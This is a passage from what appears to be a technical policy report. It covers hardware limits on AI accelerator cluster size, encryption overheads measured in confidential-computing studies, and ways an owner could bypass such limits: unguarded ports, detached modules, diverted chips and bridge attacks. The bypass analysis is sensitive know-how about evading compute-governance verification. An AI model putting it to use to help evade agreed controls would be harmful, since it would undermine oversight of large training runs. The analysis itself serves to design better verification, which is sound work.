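Asad and Grunseid's headline range of 10 to 13 percent leaves out the 8-bit run, where the loss was 24 percent. They suggest that the loss was larger because 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But the 8-bit step was longer than the 16-bit one even with encryption off, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Many developers train with 8-bit numbers to save time, and the 24 percent figure may be more relevant to them.

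They attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted communication between accelerators. If slower all-reduce were the only cause in the 16-bit run, the accelerators would have had to spend about 70 percent of each unencrypted step waiting for data. That is possible, because the run reached only about 28 percent of the B200's peak speed, but it would mean that the job was unusually heavy on communication and that a better-tuned one would slow down less. Otherwise, some of the slowdown must have come from elsewhere, such as the encrypted channel that carries commands from the host to the accelerator.

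Encryption reduces performance less when a model is answering questions. With a 229-billion-parameter model, the performance loss was about 3 percent on eight accelerators and 1.5 percent on four. It rose to 14 percent when the answers were short, because the accelerators exchange most of their data while they process the question.

Asad and Grunseid's confidential computing company would benefit from low overhead figures, which is a reason for some caution about the inference results they present first. They do not play down the training figures, which are much less favorable to their business, and they advise customers to budget for training separately.

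For an owner with 100,000 accelerators, a slowdown of 11 to 13 percent has about the same effect as leaving 10,000 to 12,000 of them idle. That loss is far greater than the cost of the silicon or the electricity. The slowdown also exceeds the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would accept under regulation, but not the 20 percent they guess owners would accept with high-level backing. The accelerators drew no more power with encryption on, and sometimes less, because they spent more time waiting. A job that takes 13 percent longer at nearly the same power still uses more energy.

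The measurements cover a single server, and a large cluster would currently lose much more on its other links. The confidential mode does not support direct transfers to the network card, so data for another server has to pass through the host processor, where software encrypts each accelerator's data on a single core. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on this route, a tenth of what Blackwell's network cards can carry, and extra processor threads did not make it faster. They expect TDISP to make this route unnecessary once accelerators, network cards and host processors all support it.

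## What encryption costs in delay and in work done by switches

Accelerators often exchange messages so small that bandwidth hardly matters. In tensor parallelism, they combine partial results about twice per layer. If a layer passes on 8,192 numbers for each token, each result takes up 16 kilobytes, which a Blackwell accelerator can put onto NVLink in 18 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The rest of the exchange time is delay. Asad and Grunseid found that a short write from one B200 to another takes 3.7 microseconds (3,700 nanoseconds) without encryption and 14.5 microseconds in NVIDIA's confidential mode, though the cipher accounts for very little of the increase.

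### What the cipher and the wiring add

Cankaya estimates that current retimers take about 60 nanoseconds to receive a signal and send it on, and expects the delay to be longer at Blackwell's link speeds. If separate modules did the encryption, data would pass through one at each end of the link, which would add at least 120 nanoseconds. A cipher inside the accelerator avoids this delay.

Encryption can add almost no delay. The keystream depends on the key and the packet number but not on the data, so the sender can compute it in advance and only has to flip bits when the data is ready. The receiver can do the same if it knows which packet number comes next. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an arrangement in which each end counts packets itself, and the receiver uses its own count instead of a number sent with the packet. In a rack of 72 accelerators, the next packet could come from any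 of 71 others, so the receiver would need keystream ready for each. Storing enough for one 256-byte packet from each takes 18 kilobytes of memory per link. If the keystream isn't computed in advance, a 14-round cipher pipeline at 1 gigahertz adds 14 nanoseconds at each end.

The receiver cannot check the authentication tag until all the data it covers has arrived. Each of Blackwell's links carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the wait is 5 nanoseconds if the tag covers a 256-byte packet and 82 nanoseconds if it covers 4 kilobytes.

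| Source of delay, one way | Cipher inside the accelerator | Separate modules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receiving and resending the signal | None | 120 ns or more |
| Computing the keystream on demand | 28 ns | 28 ns |
| Waiting for the tag | 5–82 ns | 5–82 ns |
| Total | 33–110 ns | 153–230 ns or more |

By this estimate, even separate modules would add only about 4 to 6 percent to an unencrypted short write.

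### Whether to hold data until the tag has passed

A designer could avoid the wait for the tag by passing data on as it arrives and checking it afterwards. Cryptographers normally advise against this, and here the owner could exploit it. For example, accelerator 12, which has permission to join the cluster, could send accelerator 7 a packet full of zeros. Encrypted zeros are just the keystream, so a device on the cable could write accelerator 65's gradient into the packet by flipping the bits where the gradient has a 1. Accelerator 7 would decrypt the gradient correctly and pass it on before checking the tag, so the tag would no longer keep accelerator 65's data out. Accelerator 65 would still be unable to read the cluster's traffic, so it would need another way to get the current model.

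A separate module could pass a packet on immediately and, if the tag turned out to be wrong, corrupt the error-detection bits at the end. The accelerator's link circuits would then discard the packet like any other garbled one. This is safe only if the owner's software can never read a discarded packet. Holding the data until the tag is checked is simpler and hardly slower, since the wait is at most 82 nanoseconds in these examples.

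### What Tinfoil measured

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) tested one server with eight B300s and another with eight H200s. They ran each job with both NVIDIA's confidential mode and Intel's protected virtual machine, and again with neither. Their company, Tinfoil, sells confidential computing and runs its customers' models this way.

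| | Eight B300s | Eight H200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVLink in confidential mode | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Added delay per exchange, messages up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |
| Bandwidth kept on large transfers | 89% | 94% |

The delay grew by nearly as much on the H200s, whose NVLink traffic stays unencrypted, as on the B300s, so link encryption is unlikely to be the main cause. Verma and Drean attribute the increase to setup work that the secure firmware does for every operation between accelerators. The firmware is closed, so they could not identify the exact cause.

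The two generations differ in other ways too, but a test on a single B200 supports the same explanation. Asad and Grunseid found that giving it one piece of work took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, with no NVLink traffic involved. They attribute the slower short writes between accelerators to NVLink encryption, but the H200 results make that doubtful. The H200s also lost 6 percent of their bandwidth on large transfers, so perhaps half of the B300s' 11 percent loss isn't caused by the cipher either.

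Most of the added delay seems to come from protecting a customer's commands and data from whoever runs the machines, and limiting cluster size does not require hiding the owner's commands from the owner. If NVIDIA separated link encryption from the rest of the mode, the added delay might fall from more than ten microseconds to a fraction of a microsecond. The firmware would still have to keep the link keys away from the host, and only NVIDIA could build and test such a version.

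### Why Tinfoil's training losses are larger

Verma and Drean also measured fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's parameters. A method called LoRA uses fewer computing resources by leaving those parameters fixed and training small added matrices.

| Model and accelerators | Method | Throughput lost | Extra time for the same work |
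| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | Full | 18.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | Full | 21.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |

Asad and Grunseid's figure of 10 to 13 percent is the increase in time per step, which is equivalent to a 10 to 12 percent loss of throughput. The two studies therefore differ by more than their headline figures do.

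Both teams used the same version of NVIDIA's driver and the same Intel protection, so their training jobs probably explain much of the difference. Asad and Grunseid trained with Megatron, software designed for very large runs, and their steps took between 2 and 15 seconds without encryption. Verma and Drean used standard fine-tuning recipes in another package, NeMo AutoModel. Their Llama recipes use SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about short passages. Short examples can give the accelerators less arithmetic per command, so fixed delays take up more of each step.

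On the B300, issuing one command took 26 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 7.4. A thousand commands would take about 19 milliseconds longer, adding almost a fifth to a step that normally takes 100 milliseconds. This also explains why LoRA loses more than full fine-tuning, since it does less arithmetic but needs many of the same commands. Verma and Drean do not publish the step times that would help to test this explanation. Their training figures also come from one run per setting, and they do not mention restarting the server between runs, which Asad and Grunseid found necessary.

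For a large training run, Asad and Grunseid's figures are probably the better guide, because developers tune such runs to keep the accelerators busy with long calculations. But their 8-bit run lost 19 percent of its throughput, close to Tinfoil's results for full fine-tuning. Tinfoil's H200s lost 18 percent without encrypting NVLink, which suggests that the rest of the confidential mode caused some of the losses on the B200s too.

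### Adding numbers inside the switch

Encryption between accelerators also prevents the switch from doing arithmetic for them. With in-switch reduction, the four accelerators in the earlier gradient example would send their numbers to the switch, which would add them and return 0.6 to all four.

With in-switch reduction, each accelerator sends its gradient roughly once, instead of almost twice as in a large ring. A ring also needs 14 rounds for eight accelerators and 142 for 72. Software can reduce the number of rounds by arranging the accelerators in a tree, but every round still adds delay. Because the switches add the gradients, the accelerators are also free to do other calculations in the meantime.

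NVIDIA first built in-switch reduction into its InfiniBand switches and then added it to its H100-generation NVLink switches, according to The Next Platform. NVIDIA turns it on by default in NVLink systems that support it and recommends it particularly for all-reduce. Encrypting InfiniBand traffic at the network card would also rule out reduction in the InfiniBand switches, unless they had keys.

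The switch cannot add encrypted numbers, because each sender's keystream flips a different set of bits, which makes the sum meaningless. Verma and Drean explain that the H200's confidential mode treats the NVLink switch as trusted, so the switch can read the data and add it. On Blackwell, the switch is outside the trusted hardware, so confidential mode disables addition in the switch and the accelerators go back to summing in rings or trees.

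NVIDIA's mode also disables multicast, in which the switch copies one packet to many recipients. A cluster limit might not have to disable it. A switch can copy a packet without reading it, and in Petrie and Aarne's protocol all of a sender's recipients share a session key, so each could decrypt its copy.

A different cipher might let switches still do some arithmetic on encrypted data. Each accelerator could hide a number by adding a secret offset to it instead of flipping its bits. The switch would add the hidden numbers, and the recipients would subtract the sum of the offsets. This works for whole numbers, but training mostly uses floating-point numbers, which the switch would round differently once offsets were added. The senders' ordinary authentication tags would also no longer match the sum, so the recipients would need another way to detect an unauthorised contribution.

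### Giving the switch keys

With AES-GCM, the switch needs keys to add the accelerators' data. Based on the earlier estimate for the cipher, decrypting the data and encrypting the sums would take about 11 watts per Blackwell accelerator, or 800 watts for a rack of 72, which is less than 1 percent of the rack's power.

Trust is the greater difficulty. A verifier would have to rely on a switch in the owner's possession, whereas a cloud customer would be relying on NVIDIA's switch. The switch would hold summed gradients in plaintext, which is what an owner needs to pass from one cluster to another. It would therefore need its own secure enclosure and a reliable way to prove what software it runs. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that B300 servers do not yet offer this proof. A customer can check the accelerators through attestation, but not the program that manages the switches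 or the routes it has set.

The safer choice is to accept slower sums. The 10 to 13 percent loss in training performance that Asad and Grunseid reported probably includes this slowdown already, because the confidential mode in their tests blocked multicast and NVIDIA's software normally uses in-switch reduction when it can.

It is unclear whether Rubin removes the need to choose between encrypting links and having switches add numbers. NVIDIA treats the whole 72-accelerator rack as one protected system, so it could in principle include the switches in the trusted hardware, as it did with the H200. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Rubin reduces NVLink delay by needing fewer back-and-forth messages for each write. That should help small exchanges, but it does not let a switch add numbers it cannot read.

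### The reported 61 percent slowdown

*Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, an AI-generated news article from gentic.news, reports a much larger loss of 61 percent. It cites a GitHub ticket from Verda, a European cloud company, that SemiAnalysis had publicised. The job was answering questions with Qwen3.5 397B, a large mixture-of-experts model, running in SGLang. The article attributes the whole slowdown to the missing multicast, but it omits the number of accelerators, the number of simultaneous requests and the software version. It is also unclear whether the figure is a drop in throughput or an increase in the time per answer.

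Verda sells confidential computing. An article on its website, Tümer and Rozhkov's *Privacy by architecture*, describes the performance trade-offs on Blackwell as manageable but gives no figures.

NVIDIA tested the same model on B300s and lost only 1 to 7.5 percent of throughput, using software modified to avoid multicast and to stop making the host wait each time it copies a token back from the accelerator. However, NVIDIA ran the unencrypted baseline without SGLang's option for symmetric memory, a faster way for accelerators to exchange data. NVIDIA reports that symmetric memory makes small and medium-sized exchanges up to 2.5 times as fast in eight-accelerator servers. Some of the software built on it uses hardware multicast, which the confidential mode disables. The loss could therefore be larger than 7.5 percent when compared with the fastest unencrypted setup.

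A 61 percent loss is still plausible for unmodified software under light use. Verma and Drean ran another large model, Kimi K2.6, on eight B300s with unmodified software and lost up to 57 percent of throughput when the server handled only a few requests at once. They attribute that loss to both the fixed delays and missing multicast. If Verda measured a similar case, missing multicast would explain only part of the slowdown.

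### Which jobs lose most

Delay slows a job most when the job needs many small exchanges and must wait for each one to finish. A model with 80 layers and two all-reduces per layer needs 160 exchanges to produce one token. If encryption adds 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange, it adds 1.6 to 2.4 milliseconds per token. A token that normally takes 10 milliseconds would then take 16 to 24 percent longer, before counting any other overhead.

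Encryption slows large transfers much less. Sending 1 gigabyte over a Blackwell accelerator's NVLink takes 1.1 milliseconds, so another 10 to 15 microseconds adds about 1 percent. If the accelerator can compute the next layer's gradients during the transfer, the delay may not slow training.

Encryption slows a model more when it is split across more accelerators. With a single request, Kimi K2.6 lost 41 percent of its throughput on four B300s and 54 percent on eight. With 128 requests at once, each exchange carried more data and the losses fell to 27 and 32 percent.

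The performance loss also depends on how developers divide the model. Asad and Grunseid tested one model that used tensor parallelism in part of each layer. Its loss rose from 9 to 14.5 percent as questions grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, because longer questions meant larger all-reduces. Another model, which avoided tensor parallelism and spread its experts over eight accelerators, lost 11 percent with the shorter questions and 2 percent with the longer ones. Experts do not need in-switch reduction, because they exchange different data instead of summing it, but they send many small messages, which the added delay slows.

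If the network card alone encrypted traffic, tensor-parallel traffic could stay on unencrypted NVLink, where switches could still perform reductions and encryption would add no delay. The card would then mostly encrypt large gradient transfers, which are the easiest to overlap with other work.

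## Whether accelerators can be connected around the module

An encryption module outside the accelerator protects only the wires that run through it. An unmodified accelerator sends and receives unencrypted data on its pins. An owner who can reach those pins, or any wire between them and the module, can connect two accelerators without a key, however strong the cipher is.

The limit on cluster size holds only if something keeps the owner from reaching the module's plaintext side, or if the accelerator cannot start its links without the module. Others can build a physical barrier, but only the chip maker can make the accelerator depend on the module.

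Researchers who built modules of this kind relied on a physical barrier. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with physical access could otherwise read the PCIe bus, so their design puts the controller and the accelerators together in a tamper-resistant box. Wang and colleagues also assumed that an attacker might tamper with the connection between controller and accelerator, so their design, ccAI, has a sealed chassis. Both designs are unusual in putting the cipher in separate hardware outside the accelerator. Only three of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed in *SoK* do this, while more than half put the cipher in the accelerator itself.

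A cloud customer wants such a box to stay shut, but under a cluster limit the owner would gain from opening it.

Controlling the route in software cannot replace a barrier. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a 2024 survey, points out that PCIe wiring is exposed and that an attacker with special hardware could insert packets directly. Securing the packets' intended path does not prevent this.

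### The routes and what they carry

Suppose a module encrypts all of a Blackwell accelerator's NVLink traffic, 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. The table compares that figure with the bandwidth of the other routes into and out of the accelerator. It assumes that the host processor has its own 400-gigabit network card, which the four accelerators in a tray share.

| Route | Gigabytes per second, one way | Share of the guarded link | What closes it |
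| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One NVLink port that bypasses the module | 50 | 6% | Every port runs through the module or is permanently off |
| PCIe | 128 | 14% | A second module on PCIe |
| The accelerator's network card | 100 | 11% | A cipher on the card, or a module on PCIe in front of it |
| The host's own network card | 12.5 | 1.4% | A module on PCIe, or on the card itself |
| NVLink with the module detached | 900 | 100% | An enclosure, or an accelerator that will not link without its module |
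| NVLink on an accelerator diverted before fitting | 900 | 100% | Locked links from the factory onwards |

A Blackwell accelerator has 18 NVLink ports, and a full rack uses them all. Other systems leave some unconnected, and an unguarded port can carry more data than the guarded one. When Wang and colleagues tested ccAI on an A100, their controller guarded the PCIe connection, which moves about 32 gigabytes per second in each direction, but not NVLink, which moves 300. Leaving NVLink unguarded made no difference to a customer renting a single accelerator. But an owner trying to evade a cluster limit would have a port about nine times as fast as the guarded one, and only the chassis would block access to it.

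PCIe needs its own module because it leads to the host processor, through which data can leave by several routes. Petrie and Aarne describe three networks in a Blackwell rack, one between accelerators, one to storage and the internet, and one for maintenance. They also note that each tray has eight PCIe slots for drives, some of which may be empty, and suggest plugging a monitoring device into one. Such a slot may also accept another network card.

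Even the maintenance network is fast enough to matter. A typical management port carries 1 gigabit (0.125 gigabytes) per second, so the 18 trays in a rack could together send 2.25 gigabytes per second. That is more than twice the limit the US government suggested in 2023 for a group of 256 accelerators. These figures do not show how much training such links would allow, but a designer cannot ignore a port just because it is slow.

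Some boards have no connector where a module could go. In Blackwell racks, each Grace host processor shares a board with two accelerators and connects to them over a direct link, which NVIDIA rates at 900 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. Split between the two accelerators, that is a quarter of each one's NVLink bandwidth. It would be simpler to leave the direct link without a module, put the whole tray behind one barrier and guard every cable and slot that leads out of it.

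A module on the network card leaves the faster link, NVLink, unguarded. An owner who could extend NVLink from one rack to the next would have little need for the network. Copper cables make this harder because they reach only a metre or two at these speeds, but NVIDIA designed a system for the H100 that joined up to 256 accelerators over NVLink through external switches and optical cables. To prevent such connections, the rack's NVLink wiring would have to stay behind a barrier, and its switches could have no spare ports outside it.

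### Detached modules and diverted accelerators

The owner can get a fraction of the accelerator's bandwidth through an unguarded port, or all of it by removing the module. The enclosure is the only protection against removing the module.

Someone could divert a shipment of accelerators between the chip factory and the workshop that fits the modules, and an enclosure would not help because those accelerators would never receive one.

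Diversion is a realistic worry. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers of AI chips have already reached countries under US export controls. A hundred thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. If the world's stock were equivalent to 100 million H100s, diverting that many would take only 0.1 percent of it.

Petrie and colleagues see little purpose in limiting covered accelerators to clusters smaller than those that could be built from uncovered ones. On this view, diversion raises the smallest limit worth setting. If a party had 10,000 uncovered accelerators, a treaty could not usefully cap clusters at 256, though a cap of 20,000 might still have some value.

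### Sealing the plaintext side

A barrier can surround one accelerator, a tray, a rack or a whole data centre. Petrie and Aarne expect larger barriers to be quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip.

A larger enclosure also leaves fewer links to encrypt. An enclosure around a Blackwell rack would contain all the NVLink wiring, so only the network cards and the host's other external connections would need guarding. As with encryption on the network card, the owner would not have to encrypt NVLink, but the limit could be set only in multiples of 72 accelerators.

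Repairs are the main difficulty. At the rate of interruptions that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a rack of 72 accelerators would have one about every 26 days. Many interruptions need only a restart. But if a quarter of them disabled an accelerator, the rack would lose three or four accelerators a year, and technicians could not replace them without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spares. This is easier in a rack where every accelerator connects to central switches than in Google's grid layouts, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others. Another drawback of large enclosures is that an attacker who gets through one reaches every accelerator inside.

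A small enclosure must remove concentrated heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated that an H100 giving off 700 watts through a copper wall two centimetres thick would be 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. A Blackwell accelerator can draw 1,200 watts. Coolant pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed coolant loop inside could transfer its heat to the wall. Air cooling needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metal foam so that no tool has a straight path in.

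The enclosure could just record tampering. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring in one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work. They mention that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but doubt that anyone could defeat seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.

A more ambitious enclosure would destroy the accelerator when someone broke in. It would need sensors, a battery to keep them running when the power is off, and a way to destroy the chip. Large capacitors could overload the chip, which would require extra circuits on the board but no change to the chip itself. The chip could instead have thousands or millions of antifuses scattered through it. These are tiny one-way switches that permanently disable the chip once set. They are probably harder to defeat, but only the chip maker can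 add them.

Enclosures of this kind exist for cryptographic processors, which handle small amounts of data and produce little heat. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the highest rating under the US standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how their protection works, so outsiders cannot easily judge it. This secrecy would be awkward in a treaty, where both sides need to examine the enclosure.

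### Making the accelerator depend on its module

The main alternative is to pair the accelerator and module cryptographically, which Petrie and colleagues suggest only in a footnote. They list how to pair separate components securely among their open research questions.

For pairing, the accelerator could leave the factory with its fast links locked. When technicians fit the module, the accelerator would permanently store the module's public key. At every start, it would send the module a random number, the module would sign the number with its private key, and the accelerator would check the signature before turning on its links. Without the right module, the accelerator might still work alone, but it could not join a cluster at full speed.

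This addresses detached modules and accelerators diverted after they leave the factory. However, a correct signature shows only that the module is connected somewhere, not that the data passes through it. The owner could leave the module in place to answer the accelerator's challenges and route the data around it.

The chip maker could make it harder to connect accelerators around the module by having every port check for a module separately. But a relay on the wire could pass the check through unchanged and then divert the data. To prevent that, the accelerator would have to encrypt what it sends to the module, which requires a cipher on every port. The data would then already be protected when it leaves the chip, so the module would have no reason to decrypt and re-encrypt it. The module could instead move off the data path and only hand out keys.

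Pairing therefore requires either an enclosure or encryption inside the accelerator. Pairing is still worth adding to an enclosure, because a stolen accelerator would be useless for large clusters and an owner who broke into the enclosure would have to keep the module working.

Petrie and Aarne describe a related method that makes the accelerator depend on an intact enclosure. A physically unclonable function derives a secret key from small measured irregularities in a physical object, which here could be a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements and destroys the key. If the accelerator's firmware were encrypted with that key, the accelerator could not start again after a break-in.

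They also explain why this might fail against a state. The firmware is the same for every accelerator, so the attacker needs only one readable copy, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The method in which each accelerator checks its own module's signature avoids this weakness because it has no common secret to leak. A stolen module key would still be dangerous, because a verifier cannot tell whether the genuine device or a thief's copy signed a message. Keysight (2025) describes the same problem with the keys that Intel processors use to prove their identity.

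### What firmware could do for existing accelerators

An encrypted NVLink mode needs circuits that the H100 lacks, but locking a port might need only new firmware. If so, NVIDIA could make H100s that are already deployed depend on external modules. The firmware could also turn off ports that no module covers. NVIDIA would need to confirm whether the H100 has enough protected memory to store a module's key and whether its firmware fully controls the ports.

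Such an update would have limits. Petrie and Aarne point out that firmware signature checks do not completely resist physical attacks, particularly on chips without specific defences. An owner could also decline to install the update, so inspectors would have to confirm the firmware version on each accelerator. Accelerators diverted before the update would keep running the old firmware.

ccAI avoids the question by assuming that the accelerator's firmware is honest and intact. A cloud customer can reasonably trust NVIDIA that far. In a treaty, the maker may be in the owner's own country, as Huawei is for Chinese data centres. The verifier would then depend on a company under the owner's jurisdiction to make sure that the accelerator really needed its module.

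### How the three designs compare

The argument for a separate module was that it would not depend on the chip maker. The table shows which ways to bypass it each design would leave open and how much help each would need from the chip maker.

| | Module outside an unmodified accelerator | Module paired with the accelerator | Encryption inside the accelerator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiring next to the accelerator | Open unless an enclosure covers it | Open unless an enclosure covers it | Closed |
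| Ports without a cipher | Open unless an enclosure covers them | Closed if firmware turns them off | Closed if firmware turns them off |
| Detached module | Open unless an enclosure prevents it | Closed | No module to detach |
| Accelerator diverted after manufacture | Open | Closed if it ships with locked links | Closed if its links need a permit |
| Data passed on by the host processor | Closed if a module covers PCIe | Closed if a module covers PCIe | Open on NVIDIA's current systems |
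| One broken device that joins two groups | Open | Open | Open, but the attacker must get into the chip's package |
| Help from the chip maker | Little for PCIe and the network, more for NVLink | Firmware at least, perhaps new circuits | New circuits and firmware |
| Use with existing H100s | Possible | Perhaps, with new firmware | Not for NVLink |

An unpaired module stays fully independent of the chip maker on PCIe and the network card, but preventing a bypass then depends entirely on the enclosure and the security of the supply chain. Pairing gives up part of that independence. Outsiders could still publish the module's design, inspect samples and control its keys, but they would have to trust the chip maker that no accelerator has a hidden way to start its links without the module. Inspectors could disconnect a module and confirm that the links stay off. This test would expose a crude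 failure but not a secret command that restores the links.

An open standard might restore some of the independence. VentureBeat reports that AMD has prioritized the open standards UALink and Ultra Ethernet, while NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component of its racks. If such a standard included pairing, one module design could work with several companies' accelerators, and any laboratory could test a chip against the specification. But each company would still build its own chips, which could contain features outside the specification.

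Encryption inside the accelerator blocks the most ways of connecting around the module. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads*, designers have to assume that an attacker can observe the links between chips, whereas probing an accelerator's memory directly is impractical. This judgement applies to ordinary attackers, not to the sophisticated physical attacks that, as Gu and colleagues report, NVIDIA does not consider.

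### Nation-state attackers and the comparison with DRM

The researchers behind these designs have lowered their requirements over time. They call the general scheme flexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, said it was essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without destroying the device, even through highly sophisticated tampering. It also suggested that the technology could remove the need for chip registries and even human inspections.

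Petrie and colleagues were more cautious in their interim report, published the same month, which said it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states likely could, though the cost per device was difficult to estimate. They added that a state might help design the enclosure and leave a subtle weakness in it for later use.

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, had made the sceptical case that spring. He was writing about proposals to license AI chips, but most of his argument also applies to modules. He compares such schemes to digital rights management (DRM), which publishers use to stop buyers from copying films and games. In both cases the attacker owns the device, can study it indefinitely and may buy many more to practise on. Rohlf considers physical attacks usually feasible for a state that can obtain enough devices. He acknowledges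 that the secure processor in Apple's iPhone has largely withstood attack, but expects a state to invest far more in defeating a control on AI chips than anyone invests in unlocking phones.

The comparison with DRM works well for software flaws. If every module had the same programming error, an attacker who found it could exploit it in all of them, much as one cracked copy of a film can be shared with everyone. The comparison is weaker for physical attacks, because an unlocked accelerator cannot be copied and the attacker has to open each enclosure separately. Rohlf makes the same distinction, and asks that the cost of an attack at least grow in proportion to the number of devices.

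A cluster limit does not meet this standard even if each enclosure is strong, because of the bridge attack that O'Gara and colleagues describe. An owner with 100,000 accelerators in groups of 216 (three racks each) needs to break the protection on only one device in each of the 463 groups to combine them all in one training run.

Rohlf also argues that the mechanism offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, since an adversary will take the easiest route to the computing power it needs. That is too strong for a limit on cluster size, which can still restrain an owner whose accelerators without the mechanism are too few for a large training run. But it is a fair warning about a country that makes its own accelerators outside the agreement.

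### Whether detection is enough

Petrie and Aarne answer that the system only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most parties in most circumstances, rather than withstand every attack. The enclosure is one part of this, alongside random inspections, intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers. They point to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. A covert effort by a state might involve hundreds of specialists, one of whom might talk.

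The value of inspections depends heavily on how many devices the owner has changed. If it has detached the module from half its accelerators, ten random inspections have a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If it has done this to only 463 out of 100,000, then 100 inspections have a 37 percent chance, and raising the chance to 90 percent takes about 500.

Those figures assume that an inspector always recognises a broken enclosure. If inspectors recognised only half of them, 500 inspections would find the scheme 69 percent of the time. The figures also assume that the owner cannot hide the devices. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheat to change only a few accelerators that it could plausibly report as lost or unavailable. In a fleet of 100,000, several hundred failed accelerators would not look suspicious, so the verifier would have to see every accelerator that left service.

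However, the owner also has to connect the 463 groups to each other. This requires cables or switches that aren't in the declared network, and inspectors can trace cables without opening any enclosure. Network taps could also help, because an undeclared gradient is easier to spot on a monitored cable between racks than inside an accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne chose a poor historical example. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, although they write that its impromptu inspections made secret violations harder. The Soviet Union ran a very large weapons programme in secret for years after signing the convention. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 would have suited their argument better because it allowed inspections at short notice. But its inspectors were looking for missiles, which are much easier to find than a few altered accelerators among 100,000.

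Petrie and Aarne imagine that a state openly breaking the agreement would put thousands of experts to work on the problem. The limit would then be the time needed per device. If 100 teams could each open one enclosure a day without destroying the accelerator, freeing 100,000 accelerators would take almost three years. At the same rate, opening one enclosure in each of the 463 groups would take five days.

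## Whether limiting connections would limit training

An owner could still train models even if nobody opened an enclosure or ran a cable around a module. Each permitted group of accelerators could train a model by itself, and several groups could work on the same model if they rarely needed to exchange data. The effect of a limit therefore depends on how large the groups are and how much data may pass between them.

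### What one group can train alone

A key requirement at the network card leaves the scale-up links free, so the smallest group it can control is a whole pod. The amount of training a pod can do is its peak speed, times the share of that speed the software achieves, times the length of the run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists a Blackwell rack of 72 accelerators at 1.62 × 10¹⁷ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, it would perform

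1.62 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds = 5.0 × 10²³ operations

The table repeats the calculation for other groups. Google rates its Ironwood pod in 8-bit operations, and the other speeds are for 16-bit numbers.

| Group | Peak operations per second | Training in 90 days | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 Blackwell accelerators | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.6 × 10²² | 440 years |
| Blackwell rack, 72 accelerators | 1.62 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 49 years |
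| Google TPU v5p pod, 8,960 accelerators | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 years |
| Google Ironwood pod, 9,216 accelerators | 4.25 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 68 days |

A gate at the network card would thus restrict an owner of Blackwell racks but hardly affect an owner of Ironwood pods. One Ironwood pod could pass the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in just over two months without sending any data through a network card. An agreement covering both kinds of hardware would have to require keys inside the larger pods, or set its limit in computing speed instead of the number of pods.

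For racks, 40 percent may be too high. The nonprofit Open Athena is training a model with 535 billion parameters and expected to finish the main phase on 1 December, according to its *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 Blackwell racks for about three months and needs 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 2.5 × 10²³ per rack, or half the estimate in the table. The run's 792 accelerators are enough for a model of this size, so a limit in the thousands would still allow a lot of serious training.

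### Sending a gradient across the boundary

To train one model on several pods in the ordinary way, the owner must send gradients between the pods at every step. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, so its gradient is 1,342 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The table gives the time to send it once at the speed of a Blackwell accelerator's NVLink, at the speed of its network card, and under a cap of 1 megabyte per second.

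| Speed | Whole gradient through one link | Gradient split over 72 accelerators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 GB/s | 1.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 100 GB/s | 13 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| 1 MB/s for the whole group | 15.5 days | 15.5 days |

Splitting the model helps because each accelerator holds the gradient for only 1/72 of the parameters and sends it over its own link, at the same time as the others. It does not help under a cap on the whole group, since all 72 shares have to cross the same boundary. (With many copies of the model, a ring all-reduce nearly doubles each of these times.)

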